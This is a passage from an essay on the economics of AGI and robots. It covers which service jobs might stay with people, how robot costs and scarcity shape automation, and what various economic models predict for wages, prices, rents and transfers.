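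Repairing old equipment combines these difficulties, because its designers had only human arms in mind. Lee's examples are replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces. Engineers could avoid much of this work in new factories by leaving room for robots and using parts that a machine can pull out and replace. A robot could then repair the faulty part on a bench, as airlines and data centres already do with some components.

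Existing buildings and power networks would take much longer to replace, so people would probably keep some of these jobs for years after AGI arrived. An AI could guide an inexperienced worker through replacing a visible part, but it would be less help in finding a loose connection by touch behind a panel, where the worker's camera couldn't see.

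## Which small service jobs might stay with people

Even when robots can do most manual work, they will not take over every manual job at once. A hair salon may have too little work to justify a machine, and its customers may prefer a person anyway. Five obstacles could keep small service jobs with people for a while:

- varied or cramped sites, where a robot has trouble seeing and reaching
- too few busy hours to pay for a machine
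- better-paid work for robots elsewhere, while they are scarce
- customers who want a person
- licensing rules, and liability for accidents

The table applies these to seven jobs. The durations are rough guesses, counted from the year companies first sell robots that can do most manual work.

| Job | Main obstacles for robots | How long they might last |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | Short visits, low pay, cluttered homes | A few years in offices, about ten in ordinary homes |
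| Plumber on a house call | Cramped sites, licensing, liability for floods | Ten years or more in old buildings |
| Tailor | Few busy hours, some customers who value handwork | About ten years for alterations, indefinitely for a few luxury tailors |
| Waiter | Work only at mealtimes, low pay, diners who like personal service | A few years in fast food, indefinitely in expensive restaurants |
| Hairdresser | Few busy hours, low pay, licensing, loyal customers | Ten years or more, and indefinitely for some customers |
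| Home carer | Varied homes, low pay, clients who want company | Five to ten years for lifting and housework, much longer for company |
| Childminder | Parents who want a person, licensing, liability | Decades, perhaps indefinitely |

Cleaners have the least protection from robots, because few customers care who mops the floor. Few care who mends a leaking pipe either, but the pipe may be behind a boiler in an old house, where a robot would have to work partly by touch. Once robots could do that, plumbers might lose work quickly, because they are well paid and replacing them would save more money. Childminders could keep their jobs even if robots were able to do the work, since many parents might refuse to leave a child with a robot.

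### A robot in a hair salon

If a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years and needs $5,000 of upkeep a year, its owner pays an average of $15,000 a year however much it works. The cost per hour of useful work therefore depends on how many hours a year the robot is busy.

| Busy hours a year | Equivalent to | Cost of a busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8,760 | Constant use | $1.70 |
| 1,000 | About 20 hours a week | $15 |
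| 200 | About four hours a week | $75 |

American barbers, hairdressers and cosmetologists earned a median of $17.25 an hour in 2025, including tips, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Barbers, Hairstylists, and Cosmetologists*. A robot that worked as fast as a person would cost the same per hour of work if it were busy for about 870 hours a year, or 17 a week, which a popular salon could easily provide.

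A salon that employs a stylist pays her during quiet hours too, so if she cuts hair for half her shift, each busy hour costs the salon $34.50. But 80% of barbers and 48% of hairdressers work for themselves, and some rent a chair from a salon's owner. The owner doesn't pay them for quiet hours and may still collect rent, so a robot would have more trouble competing with them.

If five salons shared a robot and each used it for 200 hours, the cost would fall from $75 an hour to $15, plus transport. If each trip cost $40 and the robot worked for four hours per visit, transport would add $10 an hour. Timing is a bigger problem, because most salons would need the robot in the evenings and at weekends, when they are busiest. A robot that cut hair on Saturdays and packed boxes during the week would avoid this conflict.

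The obstacle is smaller still if the robot has other uses. Suppose the salon's robot also cleans the neighbouring shops for 1,000 hours a year, and the shops pay $10 an hour. That brings in $10,000 and leaves $5,000 of the robot's cost to spread over 200 hours of haircuts, or $25 an hour. Another 500 hours of cleaning would cover the remaining $5,000.

A machine that can only cut hair would sit idle during a hairdresser's quiet hours, which helps protect the job from such machines. Quiet hours offer much less protection against a general-purpose robot, which could mop floors between customers, provided its hands can also manage scissors. The same is true of a tailor who does alterations. The trade is too small for any company to design a special robot for it, but with AGI, the owner of a general-purpose robot might need only new software.

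### Where scarce robots would go first

While robots were scarce, their owners would send them where they could earn the most. The table compares what one robot might save in three workplaces. The hours are illustrative. The warehouse figure is Agility's assumed labour cost, and the other two are median wages, including $16.78 an hour for home carers from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*.

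| Workplace | Hours a year | Saving per hour | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy warehouse | 6,000 | $30 | $180,000 |
| Home of a client who needs long shifts of care | 3,000 | $17 | $50,000 |
| Busy hair salon | 1,000 | $17 | $17,000 |

All three savings exceed the robot's cost of $15,000 a year, so all three workplaces would use robots if there were enough. If there were only enough for warehouses, a leasing company could charge far more than a salon could afford, so the salon would keep its stylists even if a robot could cut hair perfectly. As factories made more robots, rents would fall and robots would spread to home care and then to salons.

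*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy after AGI and includes a similar effect, with computing power as the scarce resource. The model separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and moving goods, from "supplementary" work such as hospitality and crafts. Machines eventually do all the kinds of work that growth depends on. Some supplementary work may stay with people, because so many people are available that their pay is too low to justify using a machine.

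This obstacle could last about a decade, because factories might not make a billion humanoids a year until the late 2030s, or somewhat sooner with help from AI.

Households may not follow this order, since people often buy expensive machines they hardly use. Most cars, for example, are parked nearly all day. A rich family might buy a robot for convenience while a small office still hires a cleaner, so some cleaners in private homes could lose work earlier than the table of savings suggests.

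### Licences and accidents

Every US state requires barbers and hairdressers to hold a licence. Candidates usually have to graduate from an approved school and pass an exam, sometimes with a practical test of styling. Legislators wrote these rules for people, and each state would have to decide whether to change them for machines.

Such rules might last longer for services than for factories. A company could avoid a ban by moving its steelworks, as Binder expects, but few people would cross a state border for a haircut, and a home carer has to be where the client is. A determined state could protect these jobs for decades, though it might find it harder to stop people from using robots at home.

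Liability would probably be a shorter-lived obstacle to robots. A robot cutting hair would work centimetres from the customer's eyes, and a plumbing mistake can flood a house. Insurers would charge a lot at first because they would have no accident records. If robots proved safe, premiums would fall, and a human hairdresser might eventually cost more to insure than a robot.

Jobs can also survive for years without legal protection. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that phone companies already had the technology to replace their operators in 1920 but took until 1940 to do it.

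### Signs that customers want a person

Some service jobs have survived machines that seemed able to replace them. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek points out that hotels and bars still hire pianists, although self-playing pianos date from 1895. The United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. Restaurants have offered tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but 1.9 million Americans still work as waiters.

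These examples are weaker than they look. A reader replied that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person. Tablets can't carry plates or clear tables, so they have never fully automated a waiter's job. Expensive restaurants are better evidence, because they choose to employ extra people to pull out chairs and advise on wine. Ozimek accepts that lower prices can outweigh the human touch, as they did for musicians in silent cinemas.

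Imas's *What will be scarce?* uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a person provides them. Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. Imas expects such work to grow as people get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

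Imas compares this with the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food got cheaper, people spent more on manufactured goods and later on services. In a study Imas cites, rising incomes account for over three-quarters of such shifts and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. But spending on restaurants or education also covers food, buildings and equipment, so it overstates how much rich households will pay for human attention.

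### What customers will pay for

For most of the seven jobs, nobody has good data on how much extra customers would pay for a person. In the interview with Patel, Imas proposes asking customers to value a fully automated service, and then the same service with one task left to a person. For example, a clinic could automate everything except the doctor's explanation of the diagnosis.

In a related experiment by Imas and a colleague, people paid 44% more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy than if there were many. For AI-made prints, the difference was only 21%. This shows that buyers find human work more exclusive. But a haircut is never one of many copies, so the experiment can't tell us how much more people would pay to get one from a person.

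Another experiment found no preference for human work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games with help from an AI, while another AI designed games on its own. Other participants then offered real money to play them. The three studies had 1,025 participants in total. In the first, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Professional designers also did worse than the AI.

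Players offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents more when they did, which was not a significant difference. Without labels, they couldn't tell the AI's games from those designed by people.

This result is bad news for tailors and others whose customers mainly want the finished product. It is weaker evidence about hairdressers, because the players never met the designers and played for only about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that people might value human work more if they knew the person who did it.

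The main evidence on childminders is a survey of 2,357 American adults, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with today's AI, and 58% if AI did the job better and more cheaply than people. Even then, they rejected AI childcare workers, therapists and clergy because they thought using AI for such work was wrong in itself. But survey respondents don't have to pay for the human care they say they prefer, and some parents might change their minds if a robot cost a tenth as much as a childminder and their friends already had one.

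Restrepo doubts that a preference for people would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is convincing for services such as medicine, where the result matters most, but less so for those such as home care, where company is often a large part of what the customer wants.

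### The long move from services to goods

Cunningham argues that a lasting preference for people would go against the trend of the past 200 years. People used to rely on a local tailor, musician and furniture-maker, but now they buy furniture from a catalogue and listen to recordings. Machines sometimes replace a service by letting people do the work themselves. *LifeVal* (2026), a study of AI in everyday consumer tasks, notes that household appliances reduced the time needed for cooking, cleaning and laundry.

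Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, examines both sides in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). To show how even a mild taste for human service could come to dominate spending, he describes a person's satisfaction as

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

Here *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human service. Goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human service only one. But once *K* passes about 0.7, doubling it cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half, so people spend a smaller share of their money on goods even though they have twice as many. If robots keep adding goods while the number of human workers stays fixed, nearly all spending eventually goes to human service.

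Trammell thinks this is unlikely because the formula leaves out new inventions. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, companies invented cars and smartphones for people to buy. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as other drinks appeared.

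Human service also takes up the customer's time. If *L* is now the share of a person's time spent with a human provider, and *N* is the quality of the machine-made alternatives, satisfaction becomes

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + *L*

If *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) is one or more, human service is not worth the time it takes, even if it is free. Trammell observes that some people who prefer driverless Waymo taxis would not take an Uber even if it were free.

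The argument about time works well for entertainment but less well for the jobs in the first table. A haircut takes up the customer's time whether a person or a robot gives it, and someone who needs help getting dressed can't do something else instead. Trammell says people have found few substitutes for work like haircuts, nursing and teaching. He thinks this is mainly because no machine has had human abilities, so he expects these jobs to become less protected once such machines exist.

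Imas replies in an essay that machine-made goods replaced craftsmen because most households couldn't afford anything else, and that richer households may return to handmade things. Trammell answers in a comment on the essay that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. History supports Trammell in the case of tailors, since even well-off families now buy factory-made clothes. But history is a poor guide to childminding, because parents have never had a machine that could do it.

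The two economists also ask different questions. Trammell asks whether wages would remain a large share of total income in the very long run, while Imas asks where people would work as goods became cheap. Both could be right, because a small share of a vastly larger income could still pay for many hairdressers.

### Why expensive haircuts would not slow the factories

Services that are hard to automate get more expensive relative to goods, an effect economists call cost disease. Suppose a haircut takes half an hour and a factory worker makes one shirt an hour. If both workers earn the same wage, a haircut costs as much as half a shirt. When better machines let the factory worker make ten shirts an hour, a haircut costs as much as five shirts. The barber's work hasn't changed, but the salon has to pay him enough to keep him from leaving for the factory.

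If industry were fully automated, barbers would have no factory jobs to leave for, but shirts would keep getting cheaper relative to a barber's time. Imas sees an advantage in this, because a growing share of spending would go to work that people still do.

Binder's point that industry can grow without robot babysitters applies to haircuts too. Trammell's model makes this explicit:

*K*ₜ₊₁ − *K*ₜ = *sAK*ₜ − *δK*ₜ

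In this equation, *K*ₜ is the number of robots in year *t*, *A* is how many new robots each one can build in a year, *s* is the fraction of robots that build new ones and *δ* is the fraction that wear out each year. If *A* is 1, *s* is one half and *δ* is 10%, the fleet grows by 40% a year. Human labour appears only in a separate equation for what people consume.

GDP could be a misleading measure of such an economy. If goods made up a tenth of spending and their output doubled in a year while services stayed the same, GDP would grow by only about 10% at the old prices. Binder therefore measures physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP.

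Childminders could matter to industrial growth for the first few years. Binder expects the early boom to draw more people into factories, and parents can't take those jobs unless someone looks after their children. Once robots had replaced the factory workers, a shortage of childminders would still be a problem for families, but it would no longer slow production.

### How many people such jobs could employ

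The United States had about 170 million jobs in 2025, according to projections in Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). The table shows three occupations that might resist automation. The figure for carers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*. The figure for waiters is for 2024 and counts jobs, so it is higher than the number of people who work as waiters, which is 1.9 million.

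| Occupation | US jobs | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 million | 2.5% |
| Waiters | 2.3 million | 1.4% |
| Barbers, hairdressers and cosmetologists | 0.7 million | 0.4% |

Together these make up about 4% of American jobs. Plumbers, childminders, cleaners and tailors would add several million, but the total would still be less than a tenth of all jobs. Imas counts nearly 50 million workers, or about 29% of all jobs, in a much broader group that includes education, care and hospitality. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because it includes many people whom customers never meet, such as hotel cooks and hospital billing clerks.

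Jobs that resist automation could employ more people than they do now, but some have little room to grow. For hairdressing to employ a tenth of American workers, people would have to buy about 25 times as many haircuts, so someone who now gets one a month would have to get one almost every day.

Robots could also take over part of each job. In a hair salon, a robot might wash hair and sweep the floor while a person did the cutting. If people did a quarter of the work in Imas's 50 million jobs, the same amount of service would need 12.5 million workers.

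Care work has the most room to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, without assuming AGI, expects the United States to add about 847,000 home care jobs by 2035, one in seven new jobs, mainly because the population is ageing. A client who wanted someone present day and night would need more than four full-time carers, so a million such clients would employ about as many people as the whole occupation does now.

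## Whether households would be better off

A job as a carer or a hairdresser supports a family only if it pays enough. Households can also benefit from extra output through cheaper goods, shares in the companies that own the robots, or government payments funded by taxes on those companies. Most working families live mainly on wages, so wages matter most at first.

### How pay can rise while labour's share falls

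Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them as wages. If output doubles and the labour share drops to 40%, wages rise to 80, a gain of a third. If the share drops to 25%, wages fall to 50, a loss of a sixth. The break-even share is 30%, because 30% of 200 is 60.

The more output grows, the lower the labour share can go before workers as a group lose out.

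| Growth in output | Labour share at which total wages stay the same |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% |
| 4-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 6% |
| 32-fold | 1.9% |

Owners gain in all of these cases. When output doubles and the labour share drops to 25%, their income rises from 40 to 150.

Trammell notes that almost every economic model predicts that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Economic theory alone can't show which effect would be larger. In MIT economist Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI investment boom, workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of output, provided that companies install enough equipment before investors lose their enthusiasm.

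Total wages also don't show who earns them. If AI could do desk work several years before robots could do physical work, accountants and plumbers would fare very differently.

### If minds arrive years before bodies

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model this situation by dividing work into "intelligence" tasks, which people could do from anywhere, and physical tasks, such as surgery and classroom teaching. As AI gradually takes over the intelligence tasks, the people who did them move into physical jobs. AI pushes wages up by making physical workers more productive, but the growing competition for their jobs pushes wages down.

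With the elasticities Kording and Marinescu use, the wage is proportional to

(*Y*/*L*ₚ)^(1/σ)

where *Y* is output, *L*ₚ is the number of people in physical work and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. Wages therefore rise as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce. About 30% of Americans do physical work by their definition. If everyone else joined them, output would have to grow more than 3.3-fold to keep wages from falling.

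The table extends the earlier example in which AI makes mental work free and unlimited, with σ at one half. Mental work starts at 40% of costs, physical labour at 27% and equipment at 33%, and the amount of equipment is fixed. All figures are multiples of their original level, except the labour share, which starts at 67%.

| Desk workers who move to physical jobs | Output | Pay in physical jobs | Total wages | Labour share |
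|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 44% |
| Half | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.97 | 31% |
| All | 2.3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 24% |

If no desk workers moved to physical jobs, a plumber's pay would almost triple, while former accountants would earn nothing. Pay in physical jobs would stay above its old level until about four-fifths of desk workers had moved. Slow retraining would therefore help plumbers at the expense of accountants. If all desk workers moved, output would more than double, but every worker would earn 17% less than before.

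More equipment would help because the newcomers would have tools to work with. When Kording and Marinescu double the amount of physical capital, wages rise faster at first and reach a higher peak.

In their main simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over more tasks. They set two of the model's parameters "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory", so the result is weak evidence that wages would follow that path. The simulation also keeps the amount of AI fixed. When the amount doubles every six months instead, wages rise and then level off. AI adds far more to output in their model than in the table, because they give physical work a weight of only 20%. When they raise the weight to 35%, wages keep rising even with a fixed amount of AI.

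*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) adds that wages depend on whether displaced workers can get jobs producing the AI itself. If they can, their wages fall during the transition and then stabilise as a share of GDP; otherwise their wages keep falling. Before robots are common, the equivalent jobs would be building data centres, power plants and robot factories. Many office workers could learn this work, though perhaps not quickly enough to avoid a year or two without pay.

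### Pay once robots can do physical work

Kording and Marinescu's model covers only the period before capable robots arrive, because machines in it never become good substitutes for physical workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) goes further and defines AGI as AI able to do every task people can do. It describes wages as the result of a race between automation, which lets machines compete with people for more tasks, and investment, which provides more machines and so makes people more valuable in the tasks only they can do.

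Let *Φ* be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either gets the same amount done. Labour stays scarcer than capital, and earns more per unit, as long as

*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

If machines can do 80% of tasks, the economy needs more than four units of capital for each unit of labour to keep people from competing directly with machines. At 95%, it needs more than 19. If investors can't build capital fast enough, some people have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

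Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
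| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some hard ones remain | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

These simulations assume that owners can switch existing capital to any newly automated task. That assumption fails for robots, because owners can't convert warehouse shelves into humanoids. Korinek and Suh also consider capital that is useful only for particular tasks. Their example is computing power, but robots fit the description just as well.

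When AI first becomes able to do a manual job, there are no robots for it, so people keep doing the job at the same wage. As companies build robots, the wage falls. Once robots have replaced everyone in that job, further investment raises wages in the tasks that are left, if there are any. A slow build-up of robots would therefore delay the fall in manual wages but not prevent it. Ten or twenty million robots would have little effect on the pay of the world's billions of manual workers, although the pay of warehouse staff in rich countries might fall much sooner.

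#### How far wages could fall

In Restrepo's model, nobody can earn more for long than it would cost to replace them. The wage ceiling is

*W* = *A* × *CEU*

where *CEU* is the amount of computing power needed to do the worker's job, and *A* is the value of a unit of computing power. For physical work, Restrepo suggests counting energy as well. If a robot could do a nurse's job for $12 an hour, hospitals would eventually stop paying nurses more than that. If minds arrived first, the ceiling would apply to accountants immediately and to nurses only once hospitals could get robots.

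In Restrepo's model, wages would not fall to zero, because a person's work frees computing power for other uses. He finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. But the model includes only labour and computing power. To work, people also need tools, vehicles and buildings, and robots would compete with them for these.

Trammell includes this competition in a model where companies can spend their capital on either robots or ordinary equipment. If capital earns a third of income, his equations imply that wages change in the long run by a factor of

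(*P*/2*k*)^(1/3)

where *P* is the cost of a robot that can do one person's job and *k* is the value of the equipment each worker has today. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, or about $290,000 per worker. If half of that helps people do their jobs (much of the rest is housing), *k* is about $150,000. Wages would then stay the same if a robot cost $300,000, but fall by 31% if it cost $100,000 and by 54% if it cost $30,000.

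The cheap robots that make an economy grow fastest would therefore also reduce wages the most. This calculation leaves out new technology, which could offset much of the loss. If AI also made everything twice as productive, wages would fall by only 7%, even with $30,000 robots.

Trammell also disputes how far wages fall in Korinek and Suh's simulations. The level where wages settle depends on how the production formula changes as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and he argues that Korinek and Suh had no particular reason to choose their version. Their account of when wages fall is more useful than their estimate of how far wages fall.

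#### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett makes the most pessimistic forecast, in an essay for Epoch AI. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Like Korinek and Suh, he means AGI that can also do physical work, so his argument applies once robots are available.

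In the short run, Barnett expects AI workers to multiply faster than factories, roads and railways, so each worker would have less to work with. In the long run, people and machines would compete for land and energy, which investment can't create. Farmers might have to outbid data centres for land, which would make food expensive. When only people can work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because starvation would reduce the number of workers. With AGI, wages could fall as low as the cost of running a machine, even if that is below subsistence.

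Economists sometimes reply that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning there would always be work worth leaving to them. Barnett agrees but points out that such work might not pay enough to buy food.

His long-run argument is sound, but land alone would probably take a long time to have this effect. If land and other natural resources earn 10% of income, and labour and capital both double while the supply of land stays fixed, wages fall by about 7% in the standard production function. Ten such doublings would cut wages by half, and twenty by three-quarters. AI would only have to raise productivity by about 7% per doubling to cancel the effect. Trammell considers the effect weak at present because natural resources earn a small share of income.

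Barnett's estimate of a one in three chance within 20 years therefore looks high, unless factories lag far behind AI for a long time or it is much harder to make do with less land than this formula assumes. He also stresses that people with low wages would not starve if they had dividends, welfare payments or charity to live on.

### Higher prices in the early years

Goods might get more expensive before they get cheaper. New robot factories need steel, motors, chips and builders, and so do the makers of cars, fridges and houses. Binder expects investors in robot factories to outbid them until industry has expanded.

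Something similar is already happening with memory chips. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made them scarce and raised the prices of phones and computers. People who buy these devices are paying for part of the AI build-up, whether or not they use AI.

A robot build-up would raise the prices of many more products. Workers in construction and manufacturing would probably earn more, which would offset some of the increase. Retired people on fixed incomes and office workers who had just lost their jobs would face the higher prices without higher pay. Higher interest rates would help savers but make mortgages more expensive.

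### Consuming now or later

Binder's estimate that energy output could double in about four years assumes that household consumption stays at today's level. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* also considers what would happen if households wanted to consume more. They couldn't consume more of everything in the first year, because several industries already sell households all the output they can spare. Those industries would have to expand before they could supply both households and new factories.

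After that, the speed of the build-up depends on the share of output the economy invests. The table shows how many years energy output would take to double if factories ran around the clock.

| Share of output invested | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Investing more than about 70% would not speed things up, because the industries that make machines couldn't expand any faster. Households would gain nothing from consuming less than the remaining 30%.

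Once the economy is fully automated, the choice between early and late gains is simpler. With round-the-clock shifts, an economy that reinvests everything grows at a rate of about 0.8 a year and doubles in ten months. If it reinvests half, its growth rate falls to 0.4 and it doubles in about 20 months. Households receive the other half, which also doubles every 20 months because it is a constant fraction of output.

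The next table shows how much households would get in such an economy, as a multiple of its total output at the start.

| Share of output reinvested | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 33 |

An economy that reinvests 80% of its output gives households very little for the first two years, but after four years it gives them slightly more than one that reinvests half, and after eight years almost three times as much. In Binder's fuller model, savings rates of 60–80% likewise overtake low ones within a few years.

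Binder doesn't try to predict which rate people would choose. A military race could raise it, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could lower it. Governments and large companies might also make the decision for everyone else. A retired person might reasonably prefer the 20% path, since the rewards of the 80% path could come too late for them.

#### A wealthy American's standard of living for everyone

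Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Doubling output once would not close most of that gap. The estimate leaves out things that few people can afford today but many might want if they were cheap, such as custom-built mansions.

Consumption could reach ten times today's level about 11 years after full automation. People consume roughly four-fifths of output today. If they consumed only half, output would have to grow 16-fold, or double four times, for consumption to grow tenfold. With a half-year construction delay, the first two doublings would together take 6.6 years in Binder's model and the others about two years each. Binder's own estimate is "within a decade or so". Both estimates are based on American data applied to the whole world, and poorer countries that start with less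 industry might take longer unless richer ones supplied them.

### What would stay expensive

Robots could make most goods cheap, but they couldn't add land in central London or beside a good school. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model that includes a fixed resource such as land, the resource's owners receive a constant share of output, so the rent on a given plot doubles whenever output doubles. A tenant whose wage stayed the same would soon have trouble paying.

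Robots could still slow the rise in rents by building taller blocks or fast transport links to cheaper areas, if planning rules allowed it. Human services would also stay expensive relative to goods.

The table shows what a household that spends $60,000 a year would pay for the same purchases in three situations. For housing, it separates the cost of the building from the cost of its location. In the early years, goods and buildings cost 20% more. Later they cost 75% less, but the cost of the location has doubled or quadrupled. These figures are only an illustration.

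| Spending | Today | Early years | Later, location costs double | Later, location costs quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | $24,000 | $28,800 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Building | $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Location | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Human services | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $66,800 | $44,500 | $64,500 |

Suppose this household has no investments and receives no transfers. In the early years it would need an 11% pay rise to keep up. If location costs later doubled, it would be better off even after a pay cut of a sixth, because its $50,000 wage would more than cover the $44,500 in costs. If location costs quadrupled, it would be worse off even at its old wage, although goods would be very cheap. A family that owned its home would avoid this problem, but its land would be a form of capital.

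The table leaves out what the household would gain from being able to buy things that don't exist today. A cheap robot that cooked and cleaned, or a much better medicine, might be worth more to the household than the lost income, though it would still need somewhere to live.

### Ownership and transfers

If the labour share became very small, a household's standard of living would depend mainly on what it owned or what the government paid it. If returns kept pace with an economy that doubled every 20 months, a $5,000 investment would grow to $320,000 in ten years. A family with no savings would get none of these returns, and a family that sold its shares to get through a year of unemployment would miss most of them.

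Buying shares early would not guarantee such returns, because investors may already have bid up the price. In Caballero's model, share prices can fall sharply after a boom even though the technology is real and the new equipment keeps working. A household would also have to own the right assets, since many of today's companies might not survive.

Taxes could do the same job more reliably. In the earlier example, output doubles to 200 and the labour share falls to 25%, so workers receive 50 instead of 60 and owners receive 150. A tax of about 7% on the owners' income would make up the workers' loss. Doubling workers' incomes in line with output would require a tax of about 47%, and even that would leave owners with twice as much as they had before automation.

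One comment on Trammell's essay suggests that full automation could even reduce inequality. Governments now limit taxes on high earners partly because people may work less if they keep less of their pay, but taxes would not make a robot work less. This is a good argument once the robots exist, but during the build-up a heavy tax on profits could discourage investors from building them or lead them to build elsewhere.

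Owners might also have a reason to accept transfers, because companies need customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth*, Imas describes an economy in which most people can't afford what companies make, while the rich already have all they want. Companies would then cut production and investment, and output would fall even though the technology had improved. This would happen only if the rich ran out of things to buy or build, which seems unlikely while they can still invest in more factories, power plants and data centres. Poverty during rapid growth is a more realistic danger than a fall in output.

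Whether governments would make these payments depends on politics. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. A state that could tax robots and fight with drones would need its people much less, like an oil-rich state that can ignore its citizens. Workers would have the most bargaining power before robots were plentiful, when companies still needed people to build the factories. Defending a law or public investment fund from those years might be easier than creating one later.

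Countries that owned few robots would be in a weaker position because they would have little capital income to tax. Their workers could still lose wages as manufacturers using machines in other countries undercut them. Cheap imports would help their consumers, but these countries would need something to sell in return, such as minerals, land or tourism, or would have to rely on aid.
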